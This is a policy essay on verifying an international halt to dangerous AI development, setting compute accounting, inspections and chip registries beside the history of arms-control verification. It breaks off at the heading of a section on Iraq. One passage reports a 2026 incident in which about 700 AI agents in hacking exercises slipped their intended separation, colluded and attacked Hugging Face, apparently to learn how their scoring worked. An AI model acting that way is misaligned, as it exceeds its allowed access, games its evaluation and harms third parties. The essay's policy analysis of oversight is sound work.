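# Verifying a halt to dangerous AI research in a crisis: the methods, how long they take to build, and what must exist beforehand

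## What would have to be verified, and what a crisis changes

Verifying an agreement between states means checking that each state keeps it without relying on that state's word. Inspectors do this routinely in nuclear and chemical arms control, but the methods for artificial intelligence (AI) are so far mostly proposals. The need for them would be greatest if governments decided in an emergency to stop dangerous AI development, because a state that stops alone may fall behind those that continue. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, starts from the problem that even governments that fear the technology may refuse to limit their own work if they cannot trust others to do the same.

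### How developers make a frontier model

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine what it produces from a given input. A developer finds the weights through a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips in data centres work for weeks or months, repeatedly adjusting the weights to make the model better at predicting its training data. Engineers measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) and call the computing power it uses "compute". The compute used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for the past decade, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists.

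That long first stage, pre-training, produces a model that has broad knowledge but does not yet respond well to users. In post-training, the developer trains it further on chosen examples, on people's ratings of its answers, and on tasks with checkable results, such as programming and mathematics. Post-training can make a model considerably more capable long after pre-training ends, so a halt that covered only new pre-training runs would not prevent these gains. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), builds one of its main examples around pre-training but concedes that future agreements may have to focus on post-training or inference instead.

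Inference means running a finished model to get answers or work out of it, as happens in every conversation with a chatbot. It matters for verification because most chips that can run a model can also train one, as MIRI's *Summary* of the same report points out. If an operator claims to use its chips only for inference, the chips will look the same whether or not the claim is true.

Between large training runs, staff test new ideas in many smaller experiments, and whatever works goes into the next large run. Part of the gain is in algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given quantity of compute yields. As efficiency rises, fewer chips are needed to reach the same capability, so any limit set in FLOP gradually constrains capability less.

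AI systems now do a growing share of this research. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, divides the work into software engineering, where models write the code for experiments and training runs, and "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth trying. IFP finds that models are improving fast at engineering, but the evidence on taste is less clear. Because a finished model designing experiments counts as inference, a halt that permitted all inference would also permit a research programme run by such models.

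### What a halt might forbid

An emergency agreement could leave the AI that people already use running. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, a podcast transcript for a general audience, points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and existing chatbots would keep working. A halt would therefore probably ban some of the activities above and permit the rest. Verifiers would then have to distinguish banned from permitted activities on the same machines, which is harder than confirming that a building has no power.

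The simplest candidate rule is a ban on training runs above a set number of FLOP, because the operations in a run can be counted and large runs have tended to produce the most capable models. But MIRI itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability, and a limit on run size would not restrict post-training below the limit or the experiments that raise algorithmic efficiency. A government that feared the research more than the runs would also want to ban some capability research, meaning the experiments and engineering that aim to make AI systems more capable. This second ban would target the danger more directly, but it would be much vaguer than a FLOP limit.

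Baker and colleagues caution that verifying compliance with any such rule does not show that the rule addresses the risk. Even if inspectors could prove that a model took fewer than the permitted number of operations to train, it would take a separate analysis to show that the limit dealt with the risk that prompted it. In an emergency, there might be little time for that analysis.

### Three claims a state might have to prove

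An agreement would probably begin with declarations, in which each party formally states how many chips it has, where they are, and what kind of work they run. Inspectors would then check these declarations. A state under a halt would in effect be making three claims, and proving any one of them would not prove the others.

The claim "We are not doing any large training runs" concerns chips whose locations everyone knows, so checking it means finding out what those chips have been computing.

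The claim "We are doing no dangerous research" concerns people, code and experiments that may be quite small. The technical literature offers less help with verifying this. Baker and colleagues, for instance, deliberately cover only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, to avoid intruding on smaller work. An inspector checking this claim would need to go inside the companies and look at what their staff and AI systems were working on.

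Even perfect monitoring of every declared building would not verify the claim "We have no hidden site", because that claim is about whatever the declaration leaves out. Baker and colleagues treat checking it as a separate problem from accounting for the known data centres. They include in this problem large collections of chips that a state has scattered over many places so that no single site stands out.

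All three are claims that something is not happening, which are harder to prove than claims that something happened. A developer who says that it put a model through an agreed safety test can produce the model, the test and the result, and an inspector can repeat the test. There are difficulties, such as making sure that the tested model is the one in use (a concern Scher and Thiergart raise), but one good demonstration provides most of the proof. Showing that a training run did not take place requires complete evidence rather than a single demonstration, because any missing part of the record could contain the violation.

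A hypothetical example shows how complete the accounting must be. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its operator can convincingly explain 95 per cent of them, the remaining 360,000 are equivalent to 500 chips running day and night. That is too little to worry about at one site, but twenty such sites would leave the equivalent of 10,000 chips working full time on something unknown. Scher and Thiergart take this seriously because distributed training techniques can split one run across several locations. They suggest that groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, and that inspectors may therefore have to watch even fairly small data centres.

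The claim that research has stopped is even harder to verify, because there is no known total of ideas to check it against, as there is for chip-hours.

In practice, verifiers settle for methods that would probably reveal any violation large enough to matter, rather than proof of compliance. Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party "greater confidence" that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. A refusal to cooperate can also count as evidence. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation practice allows others to presume a violation when a state blocks inspectors, and an AI agreement could make obstruction itself a breach.

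Verification also has to detect violations in time. Governments would worry most about breakout, a secret or sudden violation meant to gain a decisive lead before the others can respond. A method that uncovers a forbidden training run a year after it ended is too slow to prevent this. The method also has to exist. Its lead time runs from the decision to build it until it works at the scale needed. For a new device that has to be placed beside a large share of the world's AI chips, that includes design, testing, manufacture and installation.

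### What a crisis changes

Lead time matters more because governments may not prepare calmly and well ahead. The crisis considered here is a warning event after which leaders want a halt within weeks. Baker and colleagues give as possible triggers a terrorist attack carried out with AI's help, a near miss, or experimental results that clearly demonstrate a severe threat. They cite the aftermath of the September 11 attacks and of the Cuban Missile Crisis as signs that threats of that size can push even rivals into deep and relatively quick cooperation.

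A smaller warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking exercises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers 7 to 13 July. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the exercises' automatic scoring worked. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot".

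The public had believed that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR published the larger figure on 26 August, more than six weeks after the event. OpenAI had invited the investigators in, and they worked on its premises for six days over three visits. The last visit was arranged because the records they had received until then were incomplete. They also had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. Their investigation covered one week of activity at one willing company, whereas inspectors checking a halt would have to cover many companies, some perhaps unwilling, month after month.

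The incident did not lead governments to halt dangerous AI research. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks later that summer to tighten security around a new model that was very good at hacking. A rival government that wanted to confirm the pause would have had little evidence besides OpenAI's own account.

At the end of July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early copy lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; IFP gives a later count of more than 1,300. The letter is about the automation of AI research and does not mention Hugging Face. The signatories fear that this automation could speed up development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They write that "the world lacks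 the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They do not ask for a slowdown now.

The letter is good evidence of what its signatories believe but weaker evidence that they are right. They know better than most people how close their employers are to automating research, but few of them specialize in verification, and IFP notes that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims. People who have studied verification in detail do agree with the letter that tools are missing. Baker and colleagues report that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or stress-tested.

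The signatories also left open what pacing would consist of. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and others have since defined pacing in different ways. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are created. IFP would set thresholds for particular kinds of automated research and, once a company crossed one, steer its chips and staff towards safety work or wider use of existing models. Inspectors would need evidence of new models' capabilities to verify the first version, and evidence of how research staff and chips are used each day to verify the second. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes in November that nobody yet knows what the word means in practice, and predicts that without preparation policymakers "will reach for a flawed version tomorrow".

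A crisis would therefore force officials to write the rule and invent the checks at the same time. They would also start with few channels of communication between governments. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that an emergency mechanism for Washington and Beijing to notify each other of serious AI incidents was still not operational in mid-November. The fear that leads governments to negotiate could also tempt one of them to cheat, since a government that thinks a technology is powerful enough to halt may also want to be the only one that has it.

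A crisis would, however, create political will that is lacking in calm years, and a good part of Scher and Thiergart's optimism depends on it. They write that many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but that physical access can often take their place, and that a frightened government might admit foreign inspectors to data centres it would never open in ordinary times.

The literature gives two answers, often in the same document, to whether verification could be built after a crisis has begun. The first is that inspectors could start at once. MIRI holds that they could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras "almost immediately" with present technology, and Baker and colleagues think that methods relying on people, such as interviews and whistleblower programmes, need relatively little preparation. The second is that most methods need years of work first. Scher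 and Thiergart say this of the vast majority of the approaches they review, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated checks built into the chips to take a few years to develop and install. Both answers can be true, and the dispute is over how much of the three claims inspectors could check with what they had on the first day, and whether that would be enough to sustain a halt until better methods arrived.

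## How established arms-control regimes verify, and how long they took to build

Since the late 1950s, governments have built several systems for checking each other's weapons. A few had inspectors in the field within months of signing. Others took decades, and the network for detecting nuclear tests still has gaps. Much of the difference came from what inspectors had to count and how much groundwork already existed.

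### Satellites and other national technical means

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union ended the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with two agreements, one capping launchers for long-range missiles and the other limiting missile defences. To verify compliance, each side relied on "national technical means", the treaty term for satellites, radars and other intelligence tools that a state runs without the other's help. Both promised not to interfere with these tools or deliberately hide things from them, but neither agreement gave inspectors a right of entry.

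Satellites repeatedly photographed the same missile fields and shipyards. Analysts counted the silos and submarine launch tubes and compared the totals with the agreed ceilings. A silo takes many months to dig and cannot move, so a new one would appear in several sets of pictures before it was ready. The negotiators limited launchers rather than missiles largely because analysts could count launchers in the pictures. The pictures could not show spare missiles in a warehouse or the number of warheads under a nose cone.

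The United States began its Corona satellite programme in 1958 and recovered its first usable film in August 1960, after a long run of failures. Analysts therefore had twelve years of practice before a treaty depended on their work.

The nearest equivalent for AI is looking for data centres from above. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect commercial satellites to be able to pick out specialised cooling units, and infrared images to reveal the heat of a large site. They also list ways to avoid detection, such as building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water or spreading the chips over several smaller sites. Even a perfect image of a data centre would not show what the chips inside are computing, just as satellite images could not show the warheads in 1972.

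### Detecting nuclear tests

Underground nuclear explosions shake the ground, as do thousands of earthquakes a year, so to verify a ban on testing, seismologists had to tell the two apart from far away.

Scientists from East and West met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to work out whether this was possible. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that the scientists had data from only one contained underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (thousands of tonnes of TNT). Their method for telling explosions from earthquakes relied on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the first wave should lift the ground at every seismic station, while an earthquake should pull it down at some of them.

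The number of stations depended on how small an explosion they had to identify. Soviet experts proposed 100 to 110 stations. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170, which would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of unidentified events, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, the experts expected to locate most of these events within a radius of about five miles, which is still a large area to search for a borehole.

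New American tests in October 1958 contradicted these estimates, although only two of the eight explosions produced usable records. In January 1959 US officials told the Soviet delegation that the network's real limit was closer to 20 kilotons than five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

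Another American physicist, Albert Latter, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity might make its signal 300 times weaker. A government panel thought ten times was more realistic. The method also proved difficult in practice. An American project to test it planned a cavity for a small explosion at a cost of $3.2 million, but by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity.

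The same panel recommended a large research effort, which became Project VELA. Before 1960, US national support for pure seismology was about $0.7 million a year. The panel outlined annual budgets of about $18 million, and the government spent at that level. VELA set up a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismographs and tested sensors in deep boreholes, which improved the signal-to-noise ratio five to ten times. Better records cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40.

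Washington asked for fewer inspections as there were fewer doubtful events to explain. It wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory in 1960, eight to ten in late 1962 and seven by February 1963. TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* dates the first Soviet offer of three inspections to August 1960. Moscow withdrew the offer in November 1961, complaining that the West only wanted to send in spies, but later offered two or three again.

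Officials looked for ways around the deadlock. In April 1963, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* reported a Western offer to spread a fixed total of inspections, believed to be 30, over seven years. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner noted that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote places with few military secrets. He suggested accepting Khrushchev's offer of three inspections for the whole country and adding a separate quota for the Kuriles. The two sides also disagreed over whether to have three or seven unmanned seismic stations, the same numbers as in the dispute over inspections. Wiesner thought the United States could give up all of these stations without much loss.

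The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that even the Kennedy administration disagreed internally about how many inspections it needed. A War on the Rocks article on verifying AI limits argues that the figures of three and seven inspections were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not technical findings. That seems right, and it suggests that better instruments alone might not have produced an agreement. In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and, in ten days, agreed to ban tests in the air, under water and in space, which each side could monitor for itself. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades.

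The more reliable way of telling explosions from earthquakes came just too late. Both send waves through the Earth's interior, but an earthquake sends much stronger waves along the surface than an explosion of similar size. In 1963, researchers compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions and found that most of the earthquakes produced surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from the explosions. Later work showed that, for events of magnitude 4.5 and above, seismologists could dismiss 90 per cent as earthquakes because they were too deep or too far out to sea to be explosions, and could identify the rest by comparing the two kinds of wave.

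Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists had the capability the United States had wanted in 1963, and that the Geneva network, which was never built, would have performed about ten times better. They were writing with hindsight, and much of the improvement came from monitoring the tests that a full ban would have stopped. But the case shows that experts underestimated a method because they had too little data, and that a treaty failed partly as a result.

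A later dispute, over how to measure underground nuclear tests, ended better. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited these tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not enter into force until December 1990, according to the Arms Control Association. The Reagan administration believed that distant seismographs, which earlier administrations had accepted, could not measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. It wanted to measure them at the test site with CORRTEX, which uses a cable lowered into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and inspectors can calculate the explosion's size from how fast the cable shortens.

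In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try out their methods together. A statement in the Reagan Library (1988) describes the plan for this Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side would measure one explosion at the other's test site. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second near Semipalatinsk that September. Both teams brought their own instruments, and the comparison led to an agreed verification protocol, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. The experiment took eight months to arrange, but it came 14 years after the treaty was signed and depended on the thaw in relations under Gorbachev.

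The worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests came last. Negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Its monitoring system is designed to have 337 facilities: 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations monitor seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* dates the first certified facilities to 2000 and the 300th to 2019. The last few are the hardest to complete, for political as well as practical reasons. By June 2025, engineers had installed 301 of the stations, according to CTBTO (2025), the organisation that runs the network.

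The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, according to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*. But nine more of 44 named states must ratify the treaty before it enters into force, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. Until then, nobody can demand an on-site inspection under it, and inspectors can only hold practice exercises.

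Electricity use is probably the closest thing AI has to a seismic signal. Wasil, Reed and colleagues think verifiers could roughly estimate the operations performed in a data centre from a good measurement of the energy reaching it, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. Permitted inference also draws power, so verifiers would have to distinguish it from training, much as seismologists had to distinguish earthquakes from nuclear tests. Seismologists learned to do this by studying many known examples of each. AI verifiers could do the same if companies let them record known training runs and known inference, and two governments could repeat the 1988 experiment by measuring agreed workloads in each other's data centres.

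### Counting missiles: the INF Treaty and New START

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A complete ban is easier to verify than a numerical limit, because finding a single banned missile proves a violation and nobody has to count them all.

Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites. Inspectors visited the sites to check the lists, watched crews destroy the missiles, and came back to confirm that the bases had closed. For thirteen years they could also make a limited number of short-notice visits.

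The INF Treaty's most unusual method was portal monitoring, in which inspectors lived beside a factory and checked what left it. American inspectors did this at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union, and Soviet inspectors did it at Magna in Utah. The Votkinsk factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked very similar. The inspectors measured vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and an X-ray machine let them examine part of a missile inside its canister. Portal monitoring covered only the factory where inspectors were stationed, so each side still needed its satellites to detect missiles from factories it did not know about.

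The United States set up its On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty began that July, only seven months after it was signed. But the talks had begun in 1981, and both sides' intelligence services had been tracking the missiles for years. The inspectors were checking lists of large objects whose approximate numbers and locations their governments already knew.

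The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 extended portal monitoring to long-range missiles. Its successor, New START, entered into force in 2011 without portal monitoring. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues suggest this was because permanent monitoring was expensive and the two countries had come to trust each other more. New START relied instead on detailed records and spot checks. Every missile and heavy bomber carried its own identification code. The two countries exchanged full lists twice a year and notified each other when items moved or changed status.

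Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. On arrival at a missile base, the inspectors received its current list, chose one missile and counted its warheads, which stayed under covers to hide their design. If the count differed from the list, the whole list became suspect. Since the host could not know which base or missile the inspectors would pick, it had to keep all its records accurate. These inspections could not find a missile that had been left off the lists and hidden elsewhere.

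New START also shows how quickly a working verification system can stop. Inspections paused during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could check this through on-site inspections any more. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026.

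Most of these procedures could easily be adapted to chips. Inspectors at the gates of semiconductor factories could count the chips that leave, and Wasil, Reed and colleagues include factory inspections among their ten methods. A registry could record each chip's serial number and location, and inspectors could check samples of its entries on surprise visits. But there would be far more items to track. New START allowed each side 800 launchers and bombers, while a single large data centre can hold over a hundred thousand chips.

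### Nuclear safeguards: how much and how fast

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, keeps track of nuclear material so that states cannot secretly move it from power stations into weapons. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material, and each facility keeps accounts much as a warehouse does. At the end of each period, inspectors compare the material that should be there with the material that is:

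material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because nobody can measure powders and liquids perfectly. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within one per cent, the error could be as large as 80 kilograms, enough for several bombs. Inspectors therefore supplement accounting with other methods. They put seals on containers that show if someone has opened them, and use sealed cameras to photograph storage areas between visits. They also count items, measure radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis.

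How closely inspectors must look depends on the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of a state making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. The glossary also estimates how long it would take to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. These estimates assume the state has already built a secret workshop, tested the process and finished every other component, and they exclude the time needed for transport and final assembly.

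Detection should take about as long as conversion, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. An earlier edition of the IAEA's glossary gives the resulting detection goals.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
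| The same materials as oxides | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

For a store of plutonium oxide, this means a check roughly every month. For fresh reactor fuel at 4 per cent enrichment, a yearly check is enough, because a state would have to divert 1,875 kilograms of uranium to obtain 75 kilograms of uranium-235 and then enrich it further. The inspection interval matches the time needed to make weapon parts least closely for metal. If a state took 8 kilograms of plutonium metal the day after a monthly visit, it could have finished parts about three weeks before the inspectors returned. The goals are a compromise between how fast a state could cheat and how many visits states and the agency can bear.

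The significant quantity also determines the size of the sample. In a store of 200 sealed cans, each holding one kilogram of plutonium, a thief would have to replace eight cans with dummies to obtain a significant quantity. If a measurement always exposes a dummy, inspectors who measure 50 cans at random miss all eight with a probability of about 0.75⁸, or 10 per cent. Measuring a quarter of the stock therefore gives them a 90 per cent chance of detecting the theft.

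A state might also take material slowly, since 22 grams a day adds up to 8 kilograms in a year. The IAEA therefore sets a quantity goal to catch slow losses over the accounting period, as well as a timeliness goal to catch sudden ones. According to FDD (2017), it gives more weight to the quantity goal in practice. Missing either goal is not in itself evidence of diversion.

These rules took more than two decades to develop. The agency's model for comprehensive agreements dates from the early 1970s, and it wrote its detailed criteria for how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of facility between 1988 and 1995. By 1995 it also knew that concentrating on declared sites was a serious weakness, because inspectors had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had run a secret programme elsewhere.

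In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme that led to the model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must declare more, including uranium mines and some research and manufacturing, and must let inspectors into more places at short notice. If the agency finds no sign of undeclared activity in the country, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999.

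It is still hard to verify that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, which is the nuclear version of the claim "We have no hidden site". Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. The International Atomic Energy Agency could draw the "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, for 75 of them. It was still evaluating whether 61 others had undeclared material or activities. Another 31 states had not brought the protocol into force.

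Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents of 24 of the agency's tools. The equivalent of the IAEA's itemised list of nuclear material is an inventory of the chips, servers and networking equipment in a data centre. Krawec rates this as hard to introduce soon, because it requires an international body with the power to demand it. A database of public information about AI development, like the one IAEA analysts use to check states' declarations, needs nobody's permission and could start much sooner. The fuller equivalent of material accounting would be compute accounting, a checkable record of what every chip did. The unexplained 5 per cent of chip-hours in the earlier data-centre example would correspond to nuclear material that is unaccounted for.

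### What a significant quantity of chips might be

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, which is about ten times the size of the largest runs of 2024, based on the figure Wasil, Reed and colleagues give. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for comparing AI chips, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format widely used for training. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, the smallest forbidden run would take about 2.9 million chip-days.

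Eight kilograms of plutonium is an amount, but 2.9 million chip-days is an amount multiplied by a time. Half as many chips can do the same work in twice as long. So the number of chips that inspectors can afford to overlook depends on how often they come:

| Time between checks | H100-equivalent chips that could finish the run undetected |
|---|---|
| One month | About 96,000 |
| Three months | About 32,000 |
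| One year | About 7,900 |

A group of 5,000 chips, the size that worried Scher and Thiergart, would need about 19 months on its own. Twenty such groups working together would need a month.

Checking for missing chips would be much easier than checking for missing plutonium. If 10,000 chips out of a listed 100,000 had disappeared, inspectors who looked for 30 randomly chosen serial numbers would have about a 96 per cent chance of discovering the loss. This check would not detect chips that were never on the list, or show what the remaining chips were doing.

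The figures would also go out of date. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little, but the computing needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms become more efficient. If the requirement halved every year, the monthly figure would fall from 96,000 chips to 12,000 in three years. An agreement would need a way to revise its numbers without renegotiating the whole treaty.

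Conversion time is harder to apply to AI. Plutonium in spent fuel takes months of chemical processing to become usable in a weapon, which gives inspectors time. A chip used to answer customers' questions can be switched to training a forbidden model within minutes, so the only delay is the length of the training run. If a dangerous model already exists, there may be almost no delay, since its owner only has to run it. Nobody has proposed a convincing significant quantity for research, where a small experiment could produce an idea that lets a later training run use much less compute.

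### Chemical weapons: inspecting an ordinary industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention is in one respect the closest precedent, because its inspectors visit commercial factories that have good reasons for handling dangerous materials. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, monitors the destruction of declared weapons and routinely inspects plants that produce or use listed chemicals above certain amounts. Inspectors compare declared quantities with plant records, look at the equipment and may take samples. They can check only a fraction of the chemical industry, and a plant that switched briefly to a banned product between visits might escape notice.

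Any member that suspects a violation can demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, and may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority. The team secures the site's boundary and watches the exits while it negotiates access. The inspected state must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival in the country, and the inspection then lasts up to 84 hours.

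The host gets those days to negotiate because the site might hold military or commercial secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Under managed access, the host may cover equipment, log out of computers, remove sensitive papers or limit inspectors to rooms they pick at random. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden parts are not used for chemical weapons. Four or five days might also be long enough to remove some evidence, although chemical traces are hard to clean away completely.

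By the mid-2020s, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had ever requested a challenge inspection, even over Syria, where states used other procedures. Accusing another member is politically risky, especially if the inspectors find nothing. If an AI agreement gave governments the same right to inspect companies' laboratories, they might also hesitate to use it. They might be more willing in a real emergency, but the evidence would be easier to destroy, since an engineer can delete a log much faster than a crew can decontaminate a chemical plant.

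Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention in Geneva from 1980 to 1992 and signed it in January 1993. A preparatory commission then spent four years hiring inspectors, writing procedures and choosing equipment, and inspections began in June 1997. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had an inspection system.

### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear inspectors can detect the radiation that plutonium and uranium emit, and they can pick up particles by wiping a cloth across a surface years after the work stopped. A finished AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the building. The evidence is the records, which the operator controls, and the model itself, which fits on a few storage drives.

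A deeper problem is that the same facility can do both permitted and forbidden work. War on the Rocks draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo has one use and is separate from civilian life, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Large AI data centres fall in between. They are big and use a lot of electricity, like an industrial plant, but the same machines may serve customers, company research and the armed forces. Inspectors who looked closely enough to rule out a forbidden run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and how its leading company organises its work.

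The strategic situation may also differ for AI. Some of the missile treaties depended on both sides accepting rough equality, since neither could disarm the other. A government that believes AI could give a permanent advantage to whichever country leads has less reason to accept equality.

Chips have one large advantage over uranium for verification. Uranium is found in many countries, but only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, and they depend on specialised machines from even fewer suppliers. If an agreement covered those companies' factories, inspectors could count new chips there, as they counted missiles at Votkinsk. This would miss chips already sold, and Wasil, Reed and colleagues warn that a state could turn to older or locally made ones.

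The shortest times below can mislead because those methods built on earlier ones. INF inspectors started within seven months of the treaty's signing because satellites had already done much of the counting, and New START inspectors drew on two decades of earlier practice.

| Method | Object counted | Years from first work to operation | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photography | Silos and launch tubes | 2 (1958–1960); 14 to the first SALT agreements | Satellite and infrared search for data centres |
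| Seismic detection from abroad | Underground explosions | About 10 (1958 to late 1960s) | Monitoring of electricity use |
| Yield measurement at test sites | Size of each explosion | 16 (1974–1990); 8 months for the joint experiment | Joint measurements of known AI workloads |
| Test-ban sensor network | Explosions anywhere in the world | 4 to the first certified facilities (1996–2000); 23 to the 300th; still incomplete | Permanent international sensors at data centres |
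| INF inspections and portal monitoring | Missiles at listed sites and factory gates | 7 months from signature (1987–1988); almost 7 years from the start of talks | Inspectors at chip factories |
| New START data exchange and spot checks | Individually numbered missiles and bombers | 1 from signature (2010–2011) | Chip registry with surprise visits |
| IAEA material accounting | Kilograms of nuclear material | About 15 (1957 to early 1970s) | Chip inventories and compute accounting |
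| IAEA Additional Protocol | Undeclared material and sites | 6 to the first broader conclusion (1993–1999) | Search for hidden data centres |
| Chemical weapons inspections | Weapons, listed chemicals and plants | 17 (1980–1997) | Short-notice inspection of data centres and AI laboratories |

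## Inspections set up in the middle of a crisis: Iraq, Syria and Iran

Inspectors have sometimes started work much sooner after a political decision than they did under any of these treaties. They started after four days in Syria in 2013, six weeks in Iraq in 1991 and eight weeks in Iran in the winter of 2013–14. These three cases are the best evidence that governments can improvise verification during a crisis. In each, inspectors could soon check much of what the state had declared, but finding what it had left out took years, and they could never confirm that nothing was hidden.

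### Iraq: access imposed after a war

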